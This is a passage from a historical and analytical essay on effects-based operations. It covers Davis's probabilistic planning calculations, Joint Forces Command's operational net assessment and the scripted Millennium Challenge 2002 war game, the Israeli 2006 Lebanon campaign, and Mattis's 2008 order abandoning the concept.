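Davis wrote his study partly for Joint Forces Command, which was then experimenting with ways of fighting that relied on effects-based operations (EBO). He sympathized with the EBO movement, which he saw as a revolt by officers who remembered how badly the United States had used air power in Vietnam and who distrusted computer models that counted destroyed tanks and left out morale. But he thought some advocates claimed far too much.

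Davis defines EBO as operations planned by treating the situation as a system and considering direct, indirect and cascading effects, which military, diplomatic, psychological or economic means may produce "with different degrees of probability". The qualification about probability is his own addition, and it lets a planner apply the same method to the sector centres and to Milosevic's thinking without claiming to know as much about his thinking. Davis also rejects the contrast between producing effects and destroying forces. A leader often gives in because he foresees his army being destroyed in the battles to come, so the ability to destroy it still matters.

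Davis thinks war is hard to predict because it is a complex adaptive system, one whose many members keep adjusting to each other. A small event can have large consequences, and the order of events matters. He gives the example of paratroopers who reach a bridge five minutes late because the wind slowed their aircraft. People may also reason differently about the same problem from one day to the next.

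A calculation illustrates what a planner can still do. An invader sends 7,000 armoured vehicles forward at 70 kilometres a day and will stop when half are lost. The defender has 300 aircraft, each flying two sorties a day and destroying two vehicles per sortie, for a total of 1,200 vehicles a day. But the aircraft must first spend two days suppressing air defences. They then need about three days to destroy 3,500 vehicles, by which time the invader has advanced about 350 kilometres. Kuwait City is less than 100 kilometres from the Iraqi border, so an invader moving at this pace would reach it before the air attacks stopped the advance.

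One proposal was to attack only the head of the column, so that the survivors behind would have to stop or push past the wreckage. In Davis's model of this attack, 324 aircraft each destroy two vehicles a day, for a total of 648. Each weapon hits fewer vehicles because the invader has spaced them 100 metres apart. If a unit collapses after losing half its strength, the attacks remove about 1,300 vehicles from the fight each day, or 130 kilometres of column. With the invader split between two columns, this pushes the front of each back by 65 kilometres a day and cuts its advance to five kilometres a day.

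The enemy can remove most of the advantage by advancing on four roads with two columns on each, because the same attacks then push each column back only about 16 kilometres a day.

Davis then imagines a commander asking where the figure of one half came from. In a study of the Arab-Israeli wars, attackers typically gave up at casualty levels that Davis converts to a loss of about 15 per cent of their armoured vehicles, and never at more than about 35 per cent. They usually stopped because the enemy had outmanoeuvred them, and seldom because of the losses themselves. If poorly motivated invaders would break at losses of a quarter, the first calculation gives an advance of roughly 240 kilometres. If early strikes on bridges and tunnels also delayed them by two days, it gives about 100 kilometres.

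Nobody can know the breaking point in advance, so Davis recommends that the commander compare the likely, best and worst results of each plan. If his aircraft attack the head of the column and the enemy proves tougher than he hoped, he loses little. The choice is much harder if he also wants to put a small ground force in the invader's path, since those soldiers may die if he is wrong. Davis ran the calculation with ten invading divisions, only 100 aircraft in place at the start, a two-day delay, and breaking points ranging from an eighth to three-eighths. The aircraft stopped the enemy at the defence line only about half the time. Against five divisions, the aircraft were very likely to succeed. Davis's hypothetical commander sends the ground force only if he is about 90 per cent sure that the line will hold and has a strong reason to want soldiers there.

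The percentages depend on assumptions that Davis chose for illustration, and a real staff would argue about every one of them. The method is still useful because it shows which assumption the plan depends on most. Davis also wants commanders to watch events and plan for changes of course, since even the best analysis will leave much uncertain.

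## Joint Forces Command's model of the enemy and Millennium Challenge 2002

Davis's study went to U.S. Joint Forces Command, a headquarters in Virginia that developed and tested ways for the American services to fight together. Around 2000 its staff began to apply EBO to whole countries. Deptula had asked what would stop people from working in a bunker for a few hours, whereas the command's staff asked what would change the behaviour of a government, an army and an economy at once. They wanted much of the answer ready before a crisis began, so they needed a model of the enemy. They called the process of building it operational net assessment (ONA).

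### Six systems, nodes and links

U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)* (2004), a pamphlet for officers who write doctrine, explains how ONA was meant to work. The process starts when the commander responsible for a region picks a country or a possible conflict. Analysts then carry out a system-of-systems analysis (SoSA), which describes the enemy as six connected systems: political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information.

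The analysts break each system into nodes and links. A node is a person, place or physical thing that forms a basic part of the system, such as a minister, a port or a power station. A link is a relationship between nodes, either physical, like the cable between a power station and a radar, or behavioural, like a minister's dependence on a general's loyalty. They look for nodes where a little pressure would change how the larger system behaves.

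Planners then choose an effect, meaning a state of the enemy's system or behaviour that they want. They find the nodes that bear on it, decide what action to take against each node, and assign diplomatic, informational, military or economic resources to the action. They also record the side effects they foresee from each action. These chains of effects, nodes, actions and resources go into a database, which could take up to a year to build for one conflict. In a crisis, staff officers would use it to prepare courses of action, rank the effects they wanted, and issue an "effects tasking order" in place of the usual operations order.

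In its pamphlet, the command describes the enemy as a complex, adaptive system, not a machine. The pamphlet quotes Clausewitz on the fog of war, tells analysts to study how the enemy sees the United States, and warns that understanding is in people's minds, not in databases. Davis had urged the same cautions, so the open question was whether a staff could act on them while working from a database.

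### The Straits of Hondo

The pamphlet uses a hypothetical case in which a commander has the ordinary objective of keeping the Straits of Hondo open to shipping and friendly forces. Under the new method, he restates it as something the enemy does or does not do, here that Red does not prevent shipping and friendly access. When a crisis comes, his planners find this too broad and split it into three: Red does not attack ships by air, does not attack them by sea, and does not mine the straits.

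Suppose the analysts have found that Red can lay mines from both ships and aircraft. Red's ports and airfields are then obvious nodes. So are Red's leader and the leaders of neutral countries, whose trade the mines would damage along with Blue's. A planner might fill in the rest of the entries like this.

| Node | Action | Resource | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port where Red keeps its minelayers | Sink them at their moorings | Naval aircraft | Wrecks block neutral merchant ships |
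| Airfield used for minelaying | Crater the runway | Cruise missiles | Red moves the aircraft to a civil airport |
| Red's leader | Warn him that mines would stop his own exports | Diplomats | He learns what Blue fears most |
| Leader of a neutral neighbour | Ask him to press Red in private | Trade concessions | Other neighbours ask for the same |

The table requires the staff to consider diplomacy and cruise missile strikes side by side. It also records the reason for each action, such as cratering a runway, so that the staff does not repeat the action once the reason no longer applies.

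It also grows quickly. Three effects with four nodes each and three possible actions per node make 36 entries. The entries affect one another. For example, a leader whose port is on fire may not listen to a private warning. Since 36 actions form 630 pairs, a staff cannot examine them all and has to guess which combinations matter.

The pamphlet describes the last step, assessment, as possibly the hardest part of EBO. The commander would have to find out whether Red had decided not to mine the straits or could no longer do so. If no mines appear, either may be true, or Red may be waiting for a better moment. The commander should stop bombing the port in the first two cases and keep his minesweepers close in the third. Deptula's planners had the same difficulty with Saddam Hussein's government in 1991.

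### A trial with 99 planners

The command tried out the planning process in a small experiment on 3–14 December 2001. Kemple, Hutchins and colleagues (2002) report in *Effects-Based Planning* that 99 people took part, organized as a joint headquarters and the air, sea, land, special-forces and political headquarters beneath it. They trained for three days and planned for five, and 88 returned a survey rating their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

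The players agreed most strongly that the subordinate headquarters had to take part in the planning, a statement that averaged 4.6. The claim that the method led to more complete or robust courses of action averaged 3.2. That is hard to distinguish from a neutral response, because with 88 answers and a typical spread of 1.1 points, chance alone could move an average by about 0.2. The players were more clearly negative about whether staff updated the ONA in good time and whether they assessed effects soon enough to help planning. Both statements averaged 2.6.

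The written comments are more informative than the averages. One experienced planner added a new effect to the database in half an hour, but he used nodes that analysts had already identified. Another player remarked that it is much easier to assess a smoking hole than an effect. Others objected to preparing only one course of action, a practice meant to leave time for more detail. One of them called what he had seen "PowerPoint deep" and thought a more aggressive enemy could get inside Blue's OODA loop.

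Another player gave the example of a commander who used to write "ensure freedom of navigation" and would now write "confine enemy fleet to mainland ports". The new wording is more precise, but it repeats the mistake of Spohn's colonel, who named the hill when he wanted the flank covered. Red could still close the straits by dropping mines from aircraft, even if Blue's navy kept every enemy ship in port.

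The study has limits. The command paid for it, some of the players were its own civilian concept developers, and no second group planned the same operation by the old method. But those conditions would tend to bias the results in the process's favor, which makes the low marks more believable. The organizers listed effects assessment among three areas that needed significant work before the much larger experiment planned for the next summer.

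### Unified Vision and Millennium Challenge

The command had already clashed with Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, over its war game Unified Vision 2001, in which he played the leader of a landlocked regional power. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), the controllers told him at a crucial point that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but the controllers assumed that future American sensors would have found them. The command then reported to Congress that the game had supported its concepts. When Van Riper protested, it promised him free play the following year.

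Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002, which ran from 24 July to 15 August. The command's final report, whose opening the Hoover Institution reproduces, lists over 13,500 participants at 25 locations. General William Kernan, the head of the command, counted 26 sites, nine live and seventeen for simulation. Zenko puts the cost at $250 million. The exercise tested the hypothesis that a joint headquarters informed by an operational net assessment (ONA) and using effects-based operations (EBO) would let the American force of 2007 conduct rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy of that year.

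Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, and Red had 90 under Van Riper, whom Kernan chose himself. Red was widely understood to stand for Iraq or Iran. A third group, the control cell, ran the game and ruled on the results of each clash.

Live troops took part alongside the simulated ones, which caused much of the later trouble. At a press briefing that September, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan explained that the C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the armed forces needed them for real operations. Paratroopers and marines had to land in that window whatever was happening in the simulated war. Kernan had promised before the experiment that Red could win. In September he said he wished he had not used the words "free play".

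### Red's headquarters

Van Riper set out his objections in a classified memorandum of 12 August 2002, before the experiment had ended. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified documents, one of its staff requested the paper in 2013 and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later. Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) is the fullest account of Red's side, but he was angry about how the game had gone when he wrote it.

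Van Riper knew that Blue could intercept almost anything Red transmitted. Red therefore used radio only for urgent tactical messages and routine administration, and sent its most sensitive orders by courier. Control towers used lamps to signal aircraft taxiing for take-off. Van Riper gave mission-type orders and relied on officers who had known one another for years to understand what he left out. He described his aim as being in command and out of control, which was close to what Boyd had recommended.

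According to the memorandum, Blue's database contained a description of this system, but Blue still planned as if destroying certain communications nodes would force Red onto mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could tap. The control cell's specialists made the same assumption when they calculated the effects of Blue's attacks, until Red's staff briefed them in detail. Blue's analysts had identified the right nodes but wrongly predicted how Red would communicate without them.

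Red also consisted of several actors. Van Riper played a general in southern Red and a retired ambassador played the country's supreme leader, and they concealed their intentions from each other. Terrorists, pirates and a fishing company had their own aims, and Red's strategy was to keep Blue guessing about who controlled whom. For the first two days the controllers restricted this strategy because the few officials playing the civilian agencies could not handle it. Van Riper saw no sign that Blue ever grasped the ambiguity. A planner filling in the table for the Straits of Hondo would have needed to know which leader's mind to change.

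### The opening strike

On 25 July Blue sent Red a declaration with eight demands, to be met by 10 a.m. on the 27th. Van Riper expected Blue to attack at that hour. The United States had recently announced a policy of pre-emption, Red had tried twice to open talks without success, and Blue's ships were already in the Gulf. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react. Early on the 27th a second group of amphibious ships passed through the straits, and Van Riper decided to strike first.

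Zenko describes missiles fired from launchers ashore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft keeping radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives headed for the fleet. Together they overwhelmed the ships' defences. Van Riper said the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

Red's strike depended on a plan that one headquarters made beforehand and many units rehearsed so that their weapons would arrive together, though people often tell the story as a victory of improvisation over planning. Van Riper centralized the planning and left the execution to subordinates who could not call him. The 1944 assault on the Orne bridges was planned and rehearsed in the same way.

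He asks in the memorandum why Blue's ONA failed to see the attack coming, but he then quotes a summary of 15 July in which Blue's analysts had largely foreseen it. They judged that Red's flights over water were consistent with training to hit a valuable American ship with air-launched and surface-launched weapons at nearly the same moment. The failure was therefore in acting on the analysis, since Blue's commanders had the warning but did not move their ships or respond to the rehearsal.

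### Sunk, out of action or fully operational

Popular accounts differ on how many ships Blue lost. Zenko says 19 were sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. The Tenth Man Podcast, following Wikipedia, lists a carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships, 16 in all.

The memorandum gives two assessments of the same attack. In one, a retired naval officer with thirty years' experience in surface ships judged what the modelled hits would have done to each vessel. He classed the losses, which included four amphibious ships, as either "destroyed" or "out of action". Popular accounts describe all the lost ships as sunk, and their totals may well combine his two categories. The control cell instead ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them an amphibious ship or a major warship. It listed as fully operational many vessels that the officer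 had judged out of action.

No official result of the game recorded 19 ships sunk. That figure comes from an expert's reading of the simulation. The smaller figure comes from a ruling by the controllers, which Van Riper says was based on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". It is fair to summarize this by saying that they "refloated" the fleet, though officially they mostly declined to count the ships as sunk.

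Kernan agreed in September that Red had sunk the fleet, but gave two reasons why he thought the result was artificial. The live amphibious ships had to keep to training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved their electronic counterparts to match. This put the fleet within sight of the shore, when the Navy would normally stay over the horizon. The model of the ships' self-defence systems had also begun firing at simulated airliners and merchant vessels, so the controllers had switched part of it off.

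Van Riper's memorandum partly answers the second point. A later check found that Blue's missiles in the simulation could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval expert removed every air-launched hit and estimated that only one more Blue ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived. The estimate does not address hits from the shore or boats, or the fleet's position. Nobody re-ran the attack with the ships over the horizon and their defences working, so nobody knows how many would have survived.

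The simulation also had errors in Blue's favour. Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors of one type than the Navy would have owned in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Red could not interfere with Blue's forces on their way to the Gulf, and the original rules barred it from starting a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m.

### After 29 July

On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions straight to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The stated reason was that Blue had not prepared the way for its landings and the live troops were due. Zenko writes that Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. This is consistent with the director bypassing him, since by then he had little left to command.

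The messages he reproduces show that Red's air-defence batteries then had to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. If this did not clear a corridor for the transport aircraft, the controllers would turn off the remaining batteries in the simulation. Red asked to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland, and the director refused. On 3 August Blue's senior adviser took over deciding where Red's chemical weapons were.

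Two days later Blue found it could not gather enough strength to attack the four disputed islands that Red was defending. The controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them, so that Blue had to plan for only the other two. Blue also wanted to kill Red's general but could not find him in the simulation. From 5 August the controllers scripted his location each day, until he was killed as scheduled on 9 August.

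On 1 August Blue's commander praised a planned raid on a terrorist group as a sign of what the ONA database could do. Van Riper says that the information for the raid had come from the special-forces team in the control cell, and that staff later worked backwards to connect it to the database. If he is right, the plan relied on the controllers' own knowledge and should not be counted as a success for ONA.

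Blue also had trouble with assessment, as the December planners had feared. By the night of 30 July, when Blue's transport aircraft were to fly in, earlier attacks had destroyed all of Red's long-range SA-20 anti-aircraft missiles, but Blue's damage assessment apparently did not show this. In September, Kernan described a different kind of error. A targeting specialist chose a weapon that would destroy what he believed an enemy arsenal contained, but the arsenal also held something else, and the attack would have killed many civilians.

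Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome beforehand. He defended individual interventions by pointing to the 36 hours, and said that in a real war Blue would have waited for the conditions it wanted. This reasonably explains why the controllers stepped in, but it does not make the later results evidence. In its 752-page final report, quoted by Zenko, the command conceded that the controllers had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", which ensured Blue's victory.

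### What the command concluded

In September 2002 Kernan sent only two of the four main concepts forward for approval, and neither EBO nor ONA was among them. He expected EBO to become the way Americans fought, but said "it ain't ready yet". The staff had built the ONA by hand, and the software it needed did not exist. Kernan also wanted systems that would let the United States "predict with certainty" what it would do and how, a far stronger demand than Davis's "different degrees of probability".

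Others in the command were more enthusiastic. Christopher Shepherd, a retired colonel who led the project for a permanent joint headquarters, told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that the experiment had met all its objectives. He estimated that the new online collaboration tools could make planning ten times more productive. According to the final report, as quoted in the 2004 pamphlet, ONA showed very strong potential and helped Blue succeed by giving it a more thorough understanding of the enemy. Participants surveyed called it useful for preparing meetings and following the situation, and thought it let the headquarters act faster, though their opinions of its content varied.

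The survey answers deserve some weight, because staff officers can tell whether a shared database helped them prepare for a meeting, even in an exercise with a scripted surrender on an island. The claim about Blue's success lacks such support because the controllers arranged that success. The claim would have been doubtful even without the scripting. According to Zenko, the final report attributed Blue's apparent win mainly to larger and better forces. There was also no second Blue headquarters fighting the same war without an ONA for comparison.

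In the conclusion of his memorandum, Van Riper writes that the result was settled from at least 31 July, that the supposed benefits of EBO and ONA never became evident, and that the command could present the event only as a training exercise. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) calls the event a "poster child" for how not to run a war game; Anderson had been on Red's team. Zenko fairly complains that most accounts rely on Van Riper's view alone, and Van Riper distrusted the concepts before he started. He also reports seeing almost no psychological or public-information work by Blue, but the controllers told him afterwards that Blue had done a good deal of it and that nobody had passed it to Red. Some of what he took for an absence of EBO was a fault in how the game relayed information.

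The opening strike cannot support the opposite conclusion either. It happened once, against ships that the training lanes had put in the wrong place, and was led by a commander who was unusually good at such attacks. A Blue staff with no ONA at all might have lost the same ships. The strike does show that a headquarters can have the right information about an enemy and still be surprised. Neither a larger database nor a return to mission command removes this old problem.

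A fair test was possible in a pure simulation, where, as Kernan said, the staff can stop, reset and replay the same events until they have the data they need. Several Blue staffs could have fought the same unrestricted Red commander, some with an ONA and some with ordinary intelligence reports, and the controllers could have compared the results. Without the live landings, there would have been no 36-hour window to protect. Bell, whose fleet Red had sunk, learned from the exercise and set up at least twenty opposing teams to challenge the plans of his later commands.

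The command went ahead with ONA, submitting a formal proposal within months of the experiment. On 8 December 2003 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior military body that decides which capabilities the services need, endorsed it. In a pamphlet published in February 2004, the command acknowledged that ONA still needed civilian agencies to share their databases, a network of expert centres, a national organization to combine their information, and analytical tools that could trace cause and effect. It doubted that these would exist soon. It also called the execution of effects-based plans the least mature part of the concept, and asked whether the new process would change how forces fought, a question the experiment had been designed to help answer.

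## Lebanon in 2006 and the end of effects-based operations at Joint Forces Command

While Joint Forces Command was still trying to make operational net assessment (ONA) work, the Israeli army wrote related ideas into its doctrine and applied them in war. In the summer of 2006 Israel fought Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shiite movement with a political party and an armed force that Iran and Syria had trained and supplied. After 34 days Israel had neither disarmed Hezbollah nor recovered the two soldiers whose capture set off the war. Two years later General James Mattis, who by then ran Joint Forces Command, cited the Israeli experience when he ordered his staff to stop using effects-based operations (EBO).

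### The doctrine of April 2006

In *We Were Caught Unprepared*, a study for the U.S. Army's Combat Studies Institute, Matthews (2008) finds two main influences on the Israeli doctrine. One was American EBO, including Warden's five rings and the rapid decisive operations that Joint Forces Command had tried out in Millennium Challenge 2002. Israeli supporters of EBO came to believe that precise air attacks on an enemy's critical military systems could immobilize the enemy, so Israel would need few or no ground troops. Dan Halutz, then commander of the air force, said in 2001 that "we also have to part with the concept of a land battle". In 2005 he became the first air force officer to head the Israel Defense Forces (IDF).

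The other influence was systemic operational design (SOD), a method that Brigadier General Shimon Naveh and his colleagues developed at the IDF's Operational Theory Research Institute. It was meant to help senior commanders think about a campaign, and about how both they and the enemy understood it, before a staff wrote the detailed plan. Naveh took much of its vocabulary from French postmodern philosophy, literary theory, architecture and psychology.

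One Israeli general used an alley to explain the idea. The enemy expects soldiers to see an alley as a place to walk through, as most people do, so he covers it with a weapon and puts booby traps behind the doors. The general decided to treat the alley as a place where nobody could walk, and his men moved by breaking through the walls of the houses instead. This example is easy to follow, but Naveh said that his method was "not intended for ordinary mortals", and many officers found it elitist or incomprehensible.

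Halutz signed a doctrine that combined the two in April 2006, three months before the war. Ron Tira, a reserve officer who planned air campaigns and corresponded with Matthews, says it ran to 170 pages and that many experienced officers understood less than half. Even the air force officers responsible for planning effects-based campaigns could not understand its definition of such a campaign. Orders had traditionally set out a mission, the commander's intent, the forces and their tasks. The new ones had headings such as "Campaign's Organizing Theme" and "Opposite System Rationale".

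The doctrine also changed the role of generals. The IDF had abolished the corps and was planning to abolish the division. A brigadier general would instead run a "campaign trend", producing one effect with the brigades, aircraft and special forces that headquarters lent him. According to Tira, the doctrine's supporters saw no use for land formations larger than a brigade and so deliberately stopped training them. Some reserve units had not trained in large formations for four to six years.

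Naveh did not accept responsibility for the result. He told Matthews that his theory was the core of the document but that Halutz had failed to connect it with the rest.

### Thirty-four days

On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah fighters crossed the border, killed three Israeli soldiers and carried off two others, who probably died of their wounds. The IDF's existing plan for war with Hezbollah called for 48 to 72 hours of air attacks while the reserves assembled, after which the government could either stop or send in the army to drive Hezbollah north of the river Litani. Halutz rejected the ground operation and proposed only an air campaign against Hezbollah's weapons and leaders and "symbolic" targets belonging to the Lebanese state. He expected the pressure to make Hezbollah leave the south and give up its arms. Israeli officials were relying on the precedent of NATO's air campaign in Kosovo, although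 even its admirers could not fully explain why it had worked. They reportedly told Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, that NATO had needed about 70 days and that they would need 35.

That night the air force destroyed 54 launchers for long-range rockets, and Halutz is said to have telephoned Prime Minister Ehud Olmert to say that the war was won. Hezbollah still had thousands of short-range Katyusha rockets, and about a hundred a day fell on northern Israel. It had scattered the launchers through villages and open country. One small team set up a launcher, another brought the rocket, a third prepared it for firing, and each left quickly. Tira describes the force as a network of autonomous cells with little contact between them. Hezbollah had watched Israel bomb Lebanon in 1993 and 1996, and had taken care not to depend on any headquarters or supply centre whose loss would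 stop the firing. The Lebanese government was too weak to restrain it, and Naveh says that nobody in Israel really believed otherwise.

As early as 14 July, Israeli intelligence analysts had concluded that the bombing and the small special-forces raids then under way would bring diminishing returns within days, and would neither free the soldiers nor cut the rocket fire below a hundred a day. The analysts predicted the results rather well, so Lebanon is weak evidence that nobody can predict the results of an effects-based campaign. Like Blue's commanders in Millennium Challenge, the people in charge had the warning and did not act on it.

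When the bombing failed, Halutz sent in battalions and brigades on raids. The raids were meant to create a "consciousness of victory" among Israelis and a "cognitive perception of defeat" in Hezbollah, rather than to destroy the rockets. He chose the town of Bint Jbeil because Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader, had made his victory speech there after Israel withdrew from Lebanon in 2000. General Udi Adam, the northern commander, protested that the old quarter alone had more than 5,000 houses and that Halutz was giving him one battalion to take the town. The battalion went in on 26 July. Nine of its soldiers died and 27 were wounded, and the army never fully secured the town. Israeli newspapers were soon asking whether the army had failed.

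Brigadier General Gal Hirsch, who commanded Division 91, wrote his orders in the language of the new doctrine. Tira read them after the war and thought the brigades could not possibly have understood them. Official investigators found that commanders in the division had not fully understood their orders, some of which gave no times while others changed every hour. One battalion stayed in the same place for several days. When orders to advance came, its commander was confused and did not carry out his mission.

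Tira explains that a field commander needs to know what to occupy and what to blow up. If his orders are to make the enemy feel "chased down", he does not know what to do and cannot judge how well he is doing.

An order of this kind looks like a good mission-type order on paper, but brigade commanders in Lebanon could not see whether Hezbollah felt chased down. They therefore could not correct themselves and had to ask headquarters, which did not know either. The major whom Spohn wanted to cover his regiment's flank, by contrast, could see whether anyone was coming round it.

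### Other reasons for the failure

The doctrine was only one of the army's problems. Since 2000 Israeli soldiers had spent most of their time policing the West Bank and Gaza, and one Israeli quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre compared the army of those years to "a large SWAT team". Some tank crews had gone years without training in their tanks. Reservists made up nearly 80 per cent of the ground forces, and one reserve battalion commander said a crew needed a five-day refresher every year. Most crews had received that much training over three years, others over five, and some had received none.

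The consequences were clearest on 12 August, when 24 tanks crossed the Wadi al-Saluki valley. Infantry had reported that the high ground was secure, but Hezbollah fighters were still there with guided missiles. They hit 11 of the tanks, and 12 Israeli soldiers died. The IDF found that none of the crews had used their smoke screens. The new doctrine may have caused much confusion, but it did not require crews to go without smoke. Matthews notes that some Israeli officers reject poor training as an explanation, because crews had also been poorly trained before Israel's victory in 1967.

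Israeli scholars have suggested other causes. Kober, in *The Israel defense forces in the second Lebanon war*, lists the leaders' slowness to recognize they were at war, the decline in the army's fighting standards caused by policing since 1987, and "post-heroic" warfare, which puts avoiding casualties ahead of most other aims. He also blames false ideas from the supposed revolution in military affairs, so EBO's family of concepts is one of several causes on his list. Wegman (2022), in *A Distorted Self-Image*, begins his list with the army's deep involvement in diplomatic negotiations.

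The Winograd commission, the official Israeli inquiry, put much of the blame on the leadership. In its interim findings, which Matthews quotes, it concluded that some of Israel's political and military elite had come to think the country was "beyond the era of wars" and that its army need not prepare for a real one. It criticized Halutz for not telling ministers about the poor state of the ground forces, or that the army's own assessments pointed to a ground operation. Amir Peretz, the defence minister, had no real knowledge of military affairs and could not easily have challenged Halutz.

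Political direction was also hesitant. One division planned for over a week to take a village above the Litani, and higher headquarters cancelled the attack each time it began. On 11 August the United Nations Security Council approved a resolution to end the fighting. Olmert and Peretz then ordered their divisions towards the river, with about three days of fighting left.

These causes are hard to separate. The doctrine discouraged training large formations, and policing duties had worn down the skills of tank crews. Matthews thinks Israel might have broken Hezbollah by sending several divisions beyond the Litani within 72 hours to clear bunkers and tunnels. Perhaps so, but those divisions would have had the same crews and reservists. The doctrine best explains why Israel relied on bombing, why the raids had such odd purposes, and why some brigades could not understand their orders, but it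 explains little of what happened in the valley.

Even the word "defeat", which Mattis used, is open to question. Lambeth, in *Israel's Second Lebanon War Reconsidered*, more mildly calls the war the IDF's most inconclusive performance since 1948. Nasrallah admitted afterwards that capturing the soldiers had been a terrible mistake, and the border stayed quiet for ten years, according to the Middle East Forum's *Reflections on the Second Lebanon War, 10 Years On*. An advocate of EBO could claim that quiet as an effect of the bombing, but would have the same trouble proving it as NATO had with Milosevic.

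### What Mattis ordered

Mattis, a Marine infantry officer, took over Joint Forces Command in November 2007. On 14 August 2008 he sent his staff a short memorandum and attached guidance, which two military journals then published. In the published text, *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he declares that "effective immediately" the command will no longer "use, sponsor, or export" the terms and concepts of EBO, ONA and system-of-systems analysis (SoSA).

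Mattis's order bound only his own command, though people often describe it as the end of EBO in the American military. It covered the command's training, doctrine work and support for the education of officers from all the services. He left NATO's "effects-based approach to operations" alone, saying it did not fully mirror the American version. He also told his staff to follow the existing joint manuals on operations and planning, which still used the word "effects" for desired outcomes.

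The order had influence outside Joint Forces Command because the Joint Chiefs had given the command a leading role in developing joint concepts. According to John Correll's *The Assault on EBO* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013), Mattis had no authority to direct joint doctrine. The Air Force did not have to follow him, but the Joint Staff gave him tacit support by saying that most of EBO had never entered joint doctrine.

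The Army had already concluded, in a doctrine update of February 2007, that EBO had no place in its doctrine. In its new operations manual a year later, it rejected the more mechanistic parts of EBO but told officers to consider the same six systems as SoSA, along with the physical setting and time. The Army kept the six systems as a checklist for understanding a place but dropped the idea that analysts could trace a chain of nodes and links from an air strike to a change in a government's behaviour.

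Mattis's nine criticisms of EBO also came partly from the Army. He presented them as conclusions that the Army, the Marine Corps and other observers had reached, and cited the 2007 update and slides from a 2005 Marine conference. The four about prediction and knowledge are that EBO assumes a level of predictability that nobody can achieve, cannot correctly anticipate how complex systems such as societies and leaderships will react, requires unattainable knowledge of the enemy, and discounts human qualities such as passion, imagination and willpower.

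The other five objections are that EBO is too prescriptive and overengineered, that it encourages centralization and micromanagement, that staffs lead it when commanders should, that it fails to give subordinates clear and timely direction, and that its terminology is confusing. These concern how headquarters work and write. A headquarters that wrote plainly, had a smaller staff and interfered less with its subordinates could avoid most of these faults while still using EBO, but the objections about prediction would be harder to avoid.

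In place of EBO, Mattis wanted mission-type orders, a clear commander's intent, and a plain account of how the available means would achieve the desired ends. He recommended the campaign design methods in the Army and Marine counterinsurgency manual, and he wanted decentralized decisions that would not depend on any single technology. He also complained that EBO had given American headquarters a "counterproductive information appetite", which is close to van Creveld's idea of information pathology.

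He kept some parts of EBO. Planners could still study nodes when choosing targets, and he accepted that effects-based thinking worked against "closed systems" such as power grids, roads and railways, where they could measure the results. But a road network is closed only until the people who use it respond, as the Iraqis did in 1991. Planners can therefore treat a bridge as a closed system if they need it to be impassable for one night, but not if they need to cut off an army's supplies for a month.

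### Prediction and chaos

Mattis relied heavily on Justin Kelly and David Kilcullen for his case against prediction. They had criticized EBO in the *Australian Army Journal* in 2004, and he quoted their argument that chaos makes war a complex adaptive system, "rather than a closed or equilibrium-based system". An equilibrium-based system, such as a room with a thermostat, returns to its setting after a disturbance, but in war, as Davis had pointed out, people keep adjusting to one another. Kelly and Kilcullen thought the aims of EBO's supporters were laudable but possibly unachievable, especially on land. Borrowing their phrases, Mattis called it an illusion that planners could predict, let alone manage, second- and third-order consequences.

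Chaos and adaptation are separate difficulties, but the quoted passage treats them as one. A mathematical system can be chaotic even though nothing in it adapts. For example, a calculation can start with a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and repeat. Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 give about 0.538 and 0.533 after two rounds, but about 0.448 and 0.719 after eight. Although the rule is known exactly, a tiny error in the starting value makes the forecast useless within eight rounds.

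Chaos therefore limits how far ahead a planner can forecast, but some short forecasts are still possible. Halutz's plan depended on several steps in sequence. Bombs had to damage Hezbollah and Lebanon, the damage had to alarm their leaders, and the alarm had to persuade Hezbollah to disarm. Deptula's plan for the Iraqi air-defence bunkers depended on only one step, that people would stop working in a building after a bomb exploded in it. An enemy who adapts is a different problem, because he can make even a short forecast wrong if he knows about it in advance. Hezbollah had six years to prepare for an Israeli air campaign.

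Mattis claims more than this when he writes that "it is not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an action". If that were generally true, it would count against his own method too, because a subordinate given a mission-type order has to predict which action will achieve its purpose. Delegation works because the subordinate predicts over hours rather than months, watches what happens and changes course. This seems a stronger reason for mission command than the claim that prediction is impossible, and it is compatible with Davis's advice to compare the likely, best and worst results of a plan.

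### Headquarters and jargon

The evidence from Lebanon is stronger for Mattis's complaints about headquarters and language. Division 91's orders were obscure, which helped leave a battalion sitting still in the middle of the war. The evidence against EBO is less clear than Mattis suggests. He writes that an analysis of the war found the EBO terminology "too complicated, vain", but the words come from an e-mail that Tira sent to Matthews. Tira was describing the whole 170-page document, whose new language owed a great deal to Naveh.

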